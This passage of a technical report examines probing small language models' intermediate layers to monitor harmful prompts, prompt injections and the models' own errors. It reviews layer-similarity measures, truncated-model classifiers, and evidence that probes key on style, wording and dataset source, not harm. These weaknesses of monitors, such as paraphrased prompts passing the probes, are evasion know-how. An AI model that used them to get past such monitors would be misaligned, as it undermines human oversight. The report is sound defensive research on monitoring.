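Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured these angles mainly in Pythia 410M. They ran 4,800 web documents through the model and recorded the angle between successive states for about 2 million tokens. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees. Most of the 22 layers in between turned it by about 26 degrees (0.45 radians), a cosine of 0.90.

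They then grouped the tokens by their sequences of 24 angles. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all made updates of roughly equal size. For the other 0.4%, the state almost stopped changing early on, and those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. Other Pythia sizes, Qwen2.5 models and Meta's OPT models gave broadly similar results, although the last layer of the OPT models did not turn the state by a large angle on average. The large final angle in Qwen2.5 may come partly from normalisation, because Liu and colleagues took the states from Hugging Face's list, and Tsatsos found that the last entry in that list is already normalised for this design.

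Distant layers can differ even when neighbouring layers are similar. Liu and colleagues also found a large angle between each update and the next, so successive updates point in mostly different directions. If every update were at a right angle to everything already in the residual stream, the cosine between an earlier state and the current one would be multiplied by 0.9 at each layer. States ten layers apart would then have a cosine of 0.35.

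Liu and colleagues consider three accounts of what the layers do:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features out of those from the layer before. Simple inputs should then need fewer layers.
- In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path in small steps.
- In ensemble averaging, many layers make separate, noisy attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

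The even updates are evidence against compositional assembly in the middle layers, as is a comparison of Pythia models with different numbers of layers. The average change in direction at each middle layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth, so deeper models seem to make smaller updates rather than add new stages.

To choose between the other two accounts, Liu and colleagues examined the loss, the average penalty for poor next-token predictions. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes:

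L = a / m^α + b / ℓ^β + c / D^γ + L₀

Here m is the width, ℓ the number of layers, D the amount of training text, and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. The estimated exponent β is 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

If ℓ layers make independent errors, the error of their average falls as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so averaging predicts that the loss falls as 1/ℓ, an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. Once training had converged, the exponent approached 3 if the deeper network changed its states smoothly, but stayed near 1 if the changes were irregular. They conclude that most middle layers of language models probably do similar work and reduce error by averaging.

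This evidence is indirect. The loss formula and the angles come from different models, and the small networks have no attention. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. They also think the layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group.

Probes at different layers can have correlated errors even if the updates have independent errors, because each probe reads the running sum of the updates. The sums after layers 8 and 9 share eight updates. If each update added an independent error of the same size, the total errors in these two sums would have a correlation of √(8/9), or 0.94. For layers 4 and 16, the correlation would be √(4/16), or 0.5.

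### Linear CKA

Two states can have a high cosine without sharing content. For example, (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine of 0.995, although their second coordinates are opposite. If every text has a first coordinate of about 20, that coordinate doesn't help distinguish one text from another. Subtracting the average state, (20, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, includes this subtraction. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare layers and networks. The states of a set of texts at one layer form a matrix X with one row per text, and the states of the same texts at another layer form Y. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

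CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when texts that are close together at one layer are also close together at the other. Rotating all the states of a layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

Suppose four texts have the states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one layer (X), and the next layer (Y) sets the second coordinate to zero. XᵀX then has two entries of 4, YᵀY and YᵀX each have one, and all other entries are zero. CKA is 16 / (√32 × 4), or 0.71. If the first coordinate is 3 or −3 instead of 1 or −1, zeroing the second coordinate gives a CKA of 0.994. In both cases, a probe for the second coordinate falls from perfect accuracy to chance.

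The small coordinate barely affects CKA because CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows. The same happens in real networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance components made probes significantly less accurate but had little effect on CKA.

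Some small language models are especially prone to this problem. Li and Subramani found that one direction carries at least 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5 1.5B. Two layers that shared only this direction would still have a CKA of about 0.99.

CKA can also be misleadingly low. Davari and colleagues proved that if two large sets of states are identical except for one state, moving that state far enough away can bring the score close to zero. Shifting one of two classes can lower the score without making the classes harder to separate. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero even for networks that compute the same function.

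Using too few texts inflates the CKA score. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA tends towards 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more coordinates than examples. With 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small, random states would score about 0.88 for 100 texts and about 0.07 for 10,000. A debiased version of the formula corrects the inflation. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses CKA only to describe the overall arrangement of states and warns against treating it as a direct measure of linear separability.

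### Removing layers

When researchers remove a layer, the next one receives h(l) instead of h(l+1). If these two states are alike, the output should change little. Early experiments mostly supported this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced the tuned lens, reported that removing any layer except the first barely worsened the model's predictions.

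In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 models with at least 124 million parameters and Pythia models with at least 410 million. Except when the change involved the most sensitive layers, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Removing or swapping the first layer severely damaged performance in both families, and so did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping neighbours in the middle did less harm than removing one of them, which suggests that the order of the middle layers matters less than their presence.

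More recent measurements show clearer harm from removing layers. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss (lower is better). Removing any one of three chosen layers from GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) raised perplexity by 5.1% to 6.5%. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the sum of the separate increases. In Pythia 1.4B, removing one layer raised perplexity by 11% and removing three raised it by 62%, even though Garcia had chosen layers that seemed safe to remove. Lad and colleagues had also found Pythia less robust than GPT-2. They suggest that this is partly because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

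Similarity between states poorly predicts which layers a model can do without. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared how much each layer changed the state's direction with how much accuracy changed when that layer was removed. They used 32-layer versions of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and weak in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15). A negative value means that accuracy tended to fall more after the removal of layers that changed the direction more. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changed the state's direction, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to later layers, which amplify the small change.

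CKA did worse than random choice in Garcia's test on Qwen3-8B, which is larger than the small models this report focuses on. Removing the layer that CKA marked as redundant raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 6.6% for a randomly chosen layer. Removing the layer chosen by Garcia's own method raised it by only 2.5%. That method swaps the weights of two layers and measures how much the model's predictions change.

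Studies also disagree about where the expendable layers are. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, 21 of 31 layers could each be removed on its own without raising perplexity by as much as 0.5 points. But when two measures of importance were each used to choose eight layers for removal, the two sets had no layers in common, with one set deep in the model and the other in the middle. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model that normalises the input of each part, as GPT-2 does, with a model called Keel, whose new design is closer to BERT's. In both, the first layer was critical, and among the later layers, removing a deeper one did more damage.

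### Similar states, shared directions and shared mistakes

For a monitor, the statement that two layers are similar can mean three things:

- The states at the two layers are similar.
- The same probe direction works at both layers.
- Probes fitted separately at the two layers make the same mistakes.

Cosines and CKA measure only how similar the states at two layers are. To find out whether a direction works at both layers, researchers have to apply a probe trained at one layer to the states of the other. They also have to compare the errors of probes at the two layers on the same test texts, because the overlap in those errors determines how much evidence the probes' agreement adds.

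A constructed example shows that probes at layers with almost identical states can make entirely different mistakes. The first coordinate of each state is large and represents the topic, which is unrelated to harm. The second coordinate is small and is an imperfect sign of harm.

| Text | Label | State at layer 8 | State at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |
| B | harmful | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
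| C | harmful | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |
| D | harmful | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| E and F | harmless | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| G and H | harmless | (−10, −1) | (−10, −1) |

The cosine between a text's states at the two layers is never below 0.98, and the CKA between the layers is 0.99995. Because each topic has equally many harmful and harmless texts, a probe trained at either layer gives the first coordinate no weight and flags texts whose second coordinate is positive. The two probes therefore use the same direction, and each classifies six of the eight texts correctly. But the probe at layer 8 misses A and C, while the probe at layer 9 misses B and D. Flagging a text when either probe does would catch all four harmful texts without a false positive. A real layer could separate A from E even though they have the same state at layer 8, because attention can bring in different information from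 their earlier tokens.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose layer 9 instead reverses the sign of the second coordinate for every text. The cosines are still about 0.98, and CKA is exactly 1, because reflecting all the states does not change CKA. Probes fitted separately to each layer would now miss the same two texts, A and C. But the probe from layer 8, applied at layer 9, would flag A, C and all four harmless texts and miss B and D. In real models the change in direction can be more gradual, as with the deception directions discussed under "Choosing one layer or combining several".

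## Classifying text from a small model's intermediate layer

When a small model is used only to read text, like the observer model described earlier, an operator can delete the layers after the probe because they have no use. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) built classifiers this way in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* and reported that they beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest general models. The classifiers scored well at almost every reported depth, including after a single layer, so it is important to know what they were detecting.

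### Layer Enhanced Classification

Sawtell and colleagues call their method Layer Enhanced Classification. It has three steps:

- Cut the model after a chosen layer and discard the later layers and the output step.
- Run each text through the remaining layers and keep one hidden state per text.
- Fit a linear classifier to these states without changing the model.

In Qwen2.5 0.5B the state has 896 numbers, so a yes-or-no classifier needs 897 parameters, including the offset. The paper calls the classifier penalised logistic regression. The software it names, scikit-learn's RidgeClassifier, in fact fits a ridge regression to labels coded as 1 and −1. It finds the w and b that minimise

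Σ (y(i) − w · h(i) − b)² + α · |w|²

Here y(i) is the label of text i, h(i) is its hidden state, and α, which the team set to 10, controls the penalty on large weights. The classifier flags a text if w · h + b is above zero. The penalty matters most when there are few examples. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, 1 for unsafe texts and −1 for safe ones. With one text of each kind, the best weight is 2 / (2 + 10), or 0.17. With 1,500 of each, it is 3,000 / 3,010, or almost 1.

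The team used two tasks, content safety and prompt injection, with 5,000 examples each. They trained classifiers on random samples of 5 to 3,000 examples and tested them on about 1,700 others. For content safety, they drew 2,500 unsafe texts from SALAD, a collection of harmful requests, and 2,500 safe ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For prompt injection, they used SPML, which pairs a system prompt (a developer's instructions to a chatbot) with a user's message. A message counts as an injection if it tries to change the behaviour that the system prompt sets.

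The scores are weighted F1. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.75, the monitor flagged two of the three harmful texts and none of the three harmless ones. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.80. With harmless texts as the class to find, F1 is 0.86. Weighted F1 averages the two F1 scores in proportion to class size, which gives 0.83.

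### Scores by layer

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The last column gives the number of training examples at which the classifier first beat GPT-4o.

| Task | Layers kept | Share of parameters | Best F1 | Examples to beat GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 5 | 43% | 0.95 | 15 |
| Content safety | 12 | 64% | 0.95 | 15 |
| Content safety | 24 (all) | 100% | 0.95 | 35 |
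| Prompt injection | 1 | 31% | 0.96 | 900 |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 64% | 0.98 | 55 |
| Prompt injection | 24 (all) | 100% | 0.97 | 1,000 |

With enough labeled examples, the choice of layer hardly matters. On 1,700 texts, a difference of 0.01 is about 17 texts, and the best F1 is the highest of many scores on the same test set. The middle layers have a clearer advantage when there are few labels, especially for prompt injection, although the exact crossing points depend on which examples the team drew.

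Sawtell and colleagues also applied the method to models already trained for these tasks. Llama Guard 3 1B, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, gave an F1 of 0.96 after 7 of its 16 layers and 0.94 after all 16. A DeBERTa model for detecting prompt injection reached 0.98 after 8 or 10 of its 12 layers and 0.94 after the last. These results agree with Skean and colleagues' finding that some intermediate layer usually performs better than the last.

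The best layer also depends on how the probe combines the tokens and whether the prompt uses the model's chat format. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, probed the same Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct model for harmful requests, using either the last token or the largest value of each coordinate across tokens, with and without the chat format. The best layer on a small validation set was different for each of the four combinations (12, 14, 20 and 22), while AUROC on the test texts stayed between 0.977 and 0.991.

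### GPT-4o and guard models as comparisons

GPT-4o scored 0.82 on content safety and 0.92 on prompt injection. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.65 (1B) and 0.71 (8B) on content safety, and the DeBERTa model scored 0.73 on prompt injection. Sawtell and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train these comparison models on their data. The classifiers had learned from examples labelled by the same convention as the test set, so part of the gap may come from different definitions of what is unsafe. GPT-4o is also an old comparison, since OpenAI released it in May 2024.

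Later tests favour the guard models more, at least for direct harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and tested the probes on five public datasets, three of which were not used for training. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each detector caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
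|---|---|---|
| Small-model probes (average) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The probes beat one guard model and lost to two. The prompts are public and well known, so the guard models' developers may have trained on them or on close variants.

Larger models give mixed results too. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural networks on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The networks reached an F1 of 82.7% on the BeaverTails collection, below published scores of 84.4% for WildGuard, 86.1% for GPT-4 and 89.9% for a guard model called BeaverDam. On AEGIS 2.0 they reached 83.5%, above WildGuard's 81.9% and Llama Guard 3's 77.3%. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that probes on a frozen Llama 3.2 3B beat several guard models on ToxicChat, a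 collection of chatbot messages. These probes combine tokens and then layers (see "Choosing one layer or combining several").

Guard models have also become as small as the models used to classify text from an intermediate layer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. A truncated Qwen2.5 is now better compared with a model like the smaller HaloGuard than with GPT-4o.

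### When the source gives away the label

In the content-safety data, every unsafe text comes from SALAD and every safe text comes from LMSYS-Chat, so a classifier could score perfectly by recognising the source, without detecting harm. The sources could easily differ in form, since SALAD is a curated set of requests and LMSYS-Chat contains whatever real users typed, perhaps including greetings, typing errors and pasted code. This is an inference from the design, not a finding by Sawtell and colleagues, who did not train a text-only baseline or test on a third source.

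One of the paper's own results shows that the hidden states contain more than which dataset a text came from. In a harder version of the task, the classifier also had to assign each unsafe text to one of 65 categories, and Qwen2.5 0.5B reached a weighted F1 of up to 0.73. Safe texts make up half the data, so they can contribute at most 0.50 to that score. The remaining 0.23 corresponds to an average F1 of at least 0.46 on the unsafe categories, far above chance. All the unsafe texts come from SALAD, so telling SALAD from LMSYS-Chat would not help the classifier separate these categories.

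The same arithmetic weakens the comparison with GPT-4o, which scored 0.44 on this version. A classifier that recognised the LMSYS-Chat texts and put every SALAD text in an arbitrary category would score about 0.50. Sawtell and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 0.5B beat GPT-4o with 35 training examples, scoring 0.45. About half of those examples would have been safe, so they covered at most about 18 of the 65 unsafe categories. Most of the classifier's score must have come from telling safe texts from unsafe ones, or LMSYS-Chat texts from SALAD texts.

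Both classes of the prompt-injection data come from SPML, so a classifier cannot use the source to tell them apart. But an F1 of 0.96 after one layer suggests that much of the classifier's performance comes from differences in wording. A text-only baseline would measure how much.

Other collections differ in simple ways, such as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, all end with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, almost never do. Checking for final punctuation separates the two with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe on the last token could detect the full stop at any layer, even from the embedding, because the full stop is that token. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before running his tests.

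Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* that simple classifiers could separate malicious prompts from normal ones with over 95% accuracy within the first few layers of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that models learn ethical concepts before any safety training. However, the malicious prompts came from three benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers may have partly recognised AI-written text.

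*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much probe scores are inflated when training and test texts share a source. Fomin collected 18 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary prompts, and trained probes on all but one dataset at a time. With Qwen3.5 2B, pooled AUROC was 0.998 when training and test texts came from the same datasets and 0.829 when the test dataset was left out of training. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger than the small models covered here, a linear classifier on the last layer identified which dataset a text came from with 89.1% accuracy.

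### Tests on cleaned and unfamiliar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether probes for malicious prompts detect harm or surface patterns. Their smallest model was Gemma 3 4B, just above the small range, and the others had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their probes used the last token's state at the last layer.

When training and test prompts came from the same collections, the probes' accuracy was above 98%. Naive Bayes, a text-only baseline that classifies a prompt by how often its words and short word sequences occur in each class, scored between 84% and 100%, with most results above 95%. Since counting words is almost enough to classify these prompts, they cannot show whether hidden states add anything. However, Wang and colleagues compared the two methods only on the collections used for training, so their results do not show how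 word counts would compare with probes on new collections.

The probes transferred badly. The researchers trained them on Alpaca and one of two malicious collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other collections. The probe on Gemma 3 4B caught 34.2% of AdvBench when trained on BeaverTailsEval and 11.9% when trained on ForbiddenQuestions. Across all the models, the share of AdvBench caught ranged from 0.4% to 43.4%. One possible explanation is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do well in training but classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

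For a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new text as benign. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, which changed their structure but kept them harmless. The table gives accuracy in per cent for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

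| Model | Original texts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the cleaned prompts, which were harmless, but passed most of the paraphrases, which had the same content. Sentence form therefore had a large effect on the verdict. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts with alarming vocabulary, so word choice mattered too.

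All the malicious training examples had one style and all the benign ones another, so the probes could separate them by style instead of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts from four collections were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of them. The models could therefore make the distinction, and the probes' failure was at least partly due to the training data. Datasets of near-identical texts with opposite labels, discussed in "Monitoring a model's own errors and falsehoods, and the effect of its size", remove much of this difference in style.

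Changing the layer did not help much. For Gemma 3 4B, probes trained on BeaverTailsEval detected 24.0% of AdvBench's harmful prompts at the first layer, 38.4% at the middle layer and 34.2% at the last. Since the first-layer probe missed 76.0% and the middle-layer probe missed 61.6%, both missed at least 37.6% of the prompts.

### Why transfer results differ

Llorente-Saguer's probes transferred much better than Wang and colleagues' probes, which caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench. After training on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, Llorente-Saguer's probes separated two sets of harmful prompts not used in training, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, from Alpaca with an average AUROC of about 0.96.

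Part of the difference comes from the measures. Suppose a probe scores the harmful prompts in a new collection between −2 and −1, and the harmless ones between −4 and −3. AUROC is 1, but a threshold of zero catches none of the harmful prompts. This shift lowers accuracy, which Wang and colleagues report, without affecting AUROC. With a threshold that flagged 1% of Alpaca, Llorente-Saguer's probes caught 87% of AdvBench, 60% of HarmBench and 65% of JailbreakBench. An operator who can reset the threshold using harmless texts from the new source would recover much of the loss, but not all.

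The training data also differ. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench all consist mainly of instructions, so the prompts' form may have helped the probes in this test instead of misleading them. Consistent with this, the probes separated HarmBench from XSTest's harmless prompts slightly better (0.979) than from Alpaca (0.961), although XSTest is supposed to be the harder comparison. Many XSTest prompts are questions, and a probe trained to associate harm with instructions would give questions low scores.

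### The cost of reading and the cost of a guard model

Nearly all the compute goes into running the model up to the layer that the classifier reads. For the classifier itself, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts two operations per coordinate for each layer a linear probe uses, which comes to 1,792 operations per token for one layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B.

Sawtell and colleagues give no timings, but their parameter counts allow an estimate of the computation. Each layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B has about 15 million parameters. The embedding table has about 136 million, but looking up a token in it takes almost no computation. At two operations per parameter, 12 layers take about 360 million operations per token. The 32 layers of Llama Guard 3 8B take about 14 billion, or 39 times as many. Removing half of the small model's layers halves its computation but reduces its size to 64%, because the embedding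 table stays.

A guard model that answers with a single token spends most of its time reading the prompt, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out. Removing layers shortens that reading time. In Llorente-Saguer's measurements, a small model with a probe took 26 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop graphics card, while guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a faster desktop card.

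Small guard models are also fast. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists latencies of about 9 milliseconds for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 models on an H100 data-centre processor, and more than 57 for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Such figures are hard to compare across studies. The same paper gives 26 to 36 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, but *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) measured about 4 seconds.

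Probing the model that is already answering the user adds the least overhead. Llorente-Saguer measured an extra 4 milliseconds. *PGuard* (2026) reports that a detector built into the main model raised the cost of serving text by 3.6%, while a second large guard model raised it to as much as 2.7 times the original. However, the main model must read the prompt before a built-in detector can score it, which *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) gives as a reason for separate screening. A truncated reader can check the prompt before the main model starts.

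### Few labels and familiar text

These classifiers transfer poorly, so the strongest case for them is for using them only on the kind of text they were trained on. A company's support chatbot, for example, receives a fairly stable stream of messages. If its operator labels harmful and harmless messages from that stream, the classifier can no longer separate the two by recognising which dataset each message came from. Wording that recurs in harmful messages would then help the classifier, as long as it remains associated with harm.

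Such a probe needs few labels. Using 12 layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B, Sawtell and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.82 on content safety with 5 examples and 0.87 with 15, though their data had the confounded sources described above. Llorente-Saguer's simplest method, which takes the difference between the average harmful and average harmless states, stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. Retraining takes so little computation that an operator can repeat it whenever the traffic changes.

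Finding the harmful examples may still take a lot of work. If 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, finding 50 of them by random sampling means reviewing about 50,000 messages. Taking harmful texts from a public collection avoids this work but reintroduces the source confound. People who want to evade the monitor can also change their wording, and Llorente-Saguer did not test his probes against such attempts.

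A fast classifier can also screen messages for a slower one. *PGuard* sends only the responses flagged by its built-in detector to an external guard model that reasons about them. The detector flagged 0.215% of the responses to Alpaca prompts, so the guard model rarely ran, and the combined score rose from 95.16 to 96.72. A truncated reader could screen messages the same way, with a threshold low enough to miss little, since the second model never receives the messages that the first one passes.

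## Monitoring a model's own errors and falsehoods, and the effect of its size

A person can usually tell from a request alone whether it is harmful, and the answer does not depend on which model processes it. Errors, however, can differ between models given the same question, so researchers have to label each model's answers separately. The wording of a false statement may also give no sign that it is false. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false, but the same sentence with "Army" is true. A hidden state can reflect this difference only if the model learned the fact during training.

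Small models store fewer facts than large ones. If a small model has stored nothing about Bruce Darnell, its states for the two sentences will differ, but the difference won't depend on which one is true. Predicting the model's own errors is somewhat easier, because a state that marks a name as unfamiliar already suggests that the model will answer wrongly. Stored knowledge also matters less when the prompt supplies the facts. Rathmayr and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter observer could compare each response with the source passages, so it needed little knowledge of the subject.

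### Probes and confidence on trivia questions

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, gave seven models 500 questions from TriviaQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. They stored hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and at the first four positions of the answer.

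The team reduced the states to the principal components that hold 95% of the variance, which left 97 to 184 numbers per state. They then trained a logistic regression probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. In each of five rounds, the probe trained on 400 questions and scored the other 100. Keeping 85% or 99% of the variance instead of 95% changed the AUROC by at most 0.02.

The baseline was the model's confidence in its answer, calculated as the product of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens, adjusted for the answer's length. For example, if the model gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the two tokens of an answer, the product is 0.36. One way to adjust for length is to take the square root, which gives 0.6 per token.

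The table shows the AUROC of both methods. The last column gives the probe's score on the final prompt token, before the answer begins. GPT-2 XL is the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Model | Correct answers | Best probe | Confidence | Probe before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
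| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Confidence beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's abstract gives the gap for Pythia 6.9B as 0.157, but the scores in its results table differ by 0.101. The real gaps may be wider than those in the table, because each probe score is the best across all layers and all five positions, while confidence has only one score.

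The probe did slightly better in the two smallest models, but the differences are too small to mean much. Pythia 160M answered only 48 questions correctly, so the AUROC of an uninformative probe would typically land about 0.04 above or below 0.5. A 12-layer model also has 60 combinations of layer and position, and the best of 60 uninformative probes could plausibly reach an AUROC of 0.583.

Roy and colleagues conclude that models below 400 million parameters have no usable signal, and they count Pythia 410M among them. This conclusion fits the 160M model but is too strong for GPT-2 small and Pythia 410M, whose probes scored higher before the answer than the probe on Pythia 6.9B did. The result for Pythia 410M is doubtful, though, because its best layer before the answer was the embedding, which reflects only the last token of the prompt. The researchers say a fault in their extraction software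 might explain this.

The study also lacks a text-only baseline. Questions about famous people are probably easier than questions about obscure ones, so a classifier that sees only the question might predict some of the errors. The probes could therefore have been partly detecting the topic.

### Warnings before the answer

A probe on the last prompt token gives a score before the model writes any text, so a system could look up documents or decline to answer at that point. The probe is less accurate than confidence in the whole answer, which is available only once the model has finished writing. For Pythia 1.4B, the probe reaches 0.663, compared with 0.749 for confidence in the finished answer.

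This advantage in timing is also smaller than it appears. The same pass through the model produces both the hidden state at the last prompt token and the probabilities for the first answer token. A low probability for the most likely token could therefore serve as an early warning without any training. Roy and colleagues did not compare their probe with this one-token score, which may be a weaker signal than confidence in the whole answer.

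They also report that in some larger models the signal is strongest before the answer begins. In Pythia 1.4B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.663 at the last prompt token to 0.580 four positions later (p = 0.012). They state that this result survives a Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, but it does not, because the correction requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

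The paper's title refers to a second experiment. The team subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right answers, added multiples of the result to the hidden state before the answer, and let the model continue. This corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models, at any of the six strengths tested. Adding this difference cannot supply an answer that the model has not stored. The experiment is less conclusive for facts that a model has stored but fails to produce, because the researchers changed only one layer and one position at a time.

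### Errors when the prompt contains the answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used prompts that don't require stored facts. Each prompt links six names to six one-word tasks, adds some distracting words and then asks for one name's task. The links are randomized for each prompt, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt. A probe on the state of the last token must pick the right task from 25 candidates. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7% of the time.

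The team followed Pythia models through training with a probe at a fixed middle layer. Accuracy ended at or barely above 16.7% in the 160M and 410M models, but reached 65% to 71% in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models. A poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the 410M model's failure, because accuracy stayed between 5.8% and 15.0% in another experiment that chose the layer on separate validation trials. Size therefore matters even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. The similar scores from 1B upwards suggest that accuracy jumps somewhere between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, although testing five models from one family isn't enough to locate the jump precisely.

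In the larger models, a probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. The fully trained 1.4B model made 272 errors in 400 trials, and the probe identified the right task in 225 of those errors. But a model's output scores can also contain information about the right answer when the model answers wrongly, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a small example. Suppose the logits for answers A and B are 0 and −2 when A is right, and 0 and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A, because its logit is higher, but the logit of B shows which answer is right. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the hidden state contains information that the output scores have lost.

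To test this, they trained one classifier on the final hidden state of Pythia 1.4B and another on the logits of the 25 candidates. The test prompts used wording that did not appear in training. On the model's errors, the hidden-state classifier was right 14.0% of the time and the logit classifier 18.1%, and the researchers detected no advantage for either. Both figures are close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the tasks in the prompt. The classifiers had only 20 training examples per task, so the new wording may not be the only cause of their low accuracy. Still, like the trivia experiment, this one gave no sign that hidden states predict errors better than output scores do.

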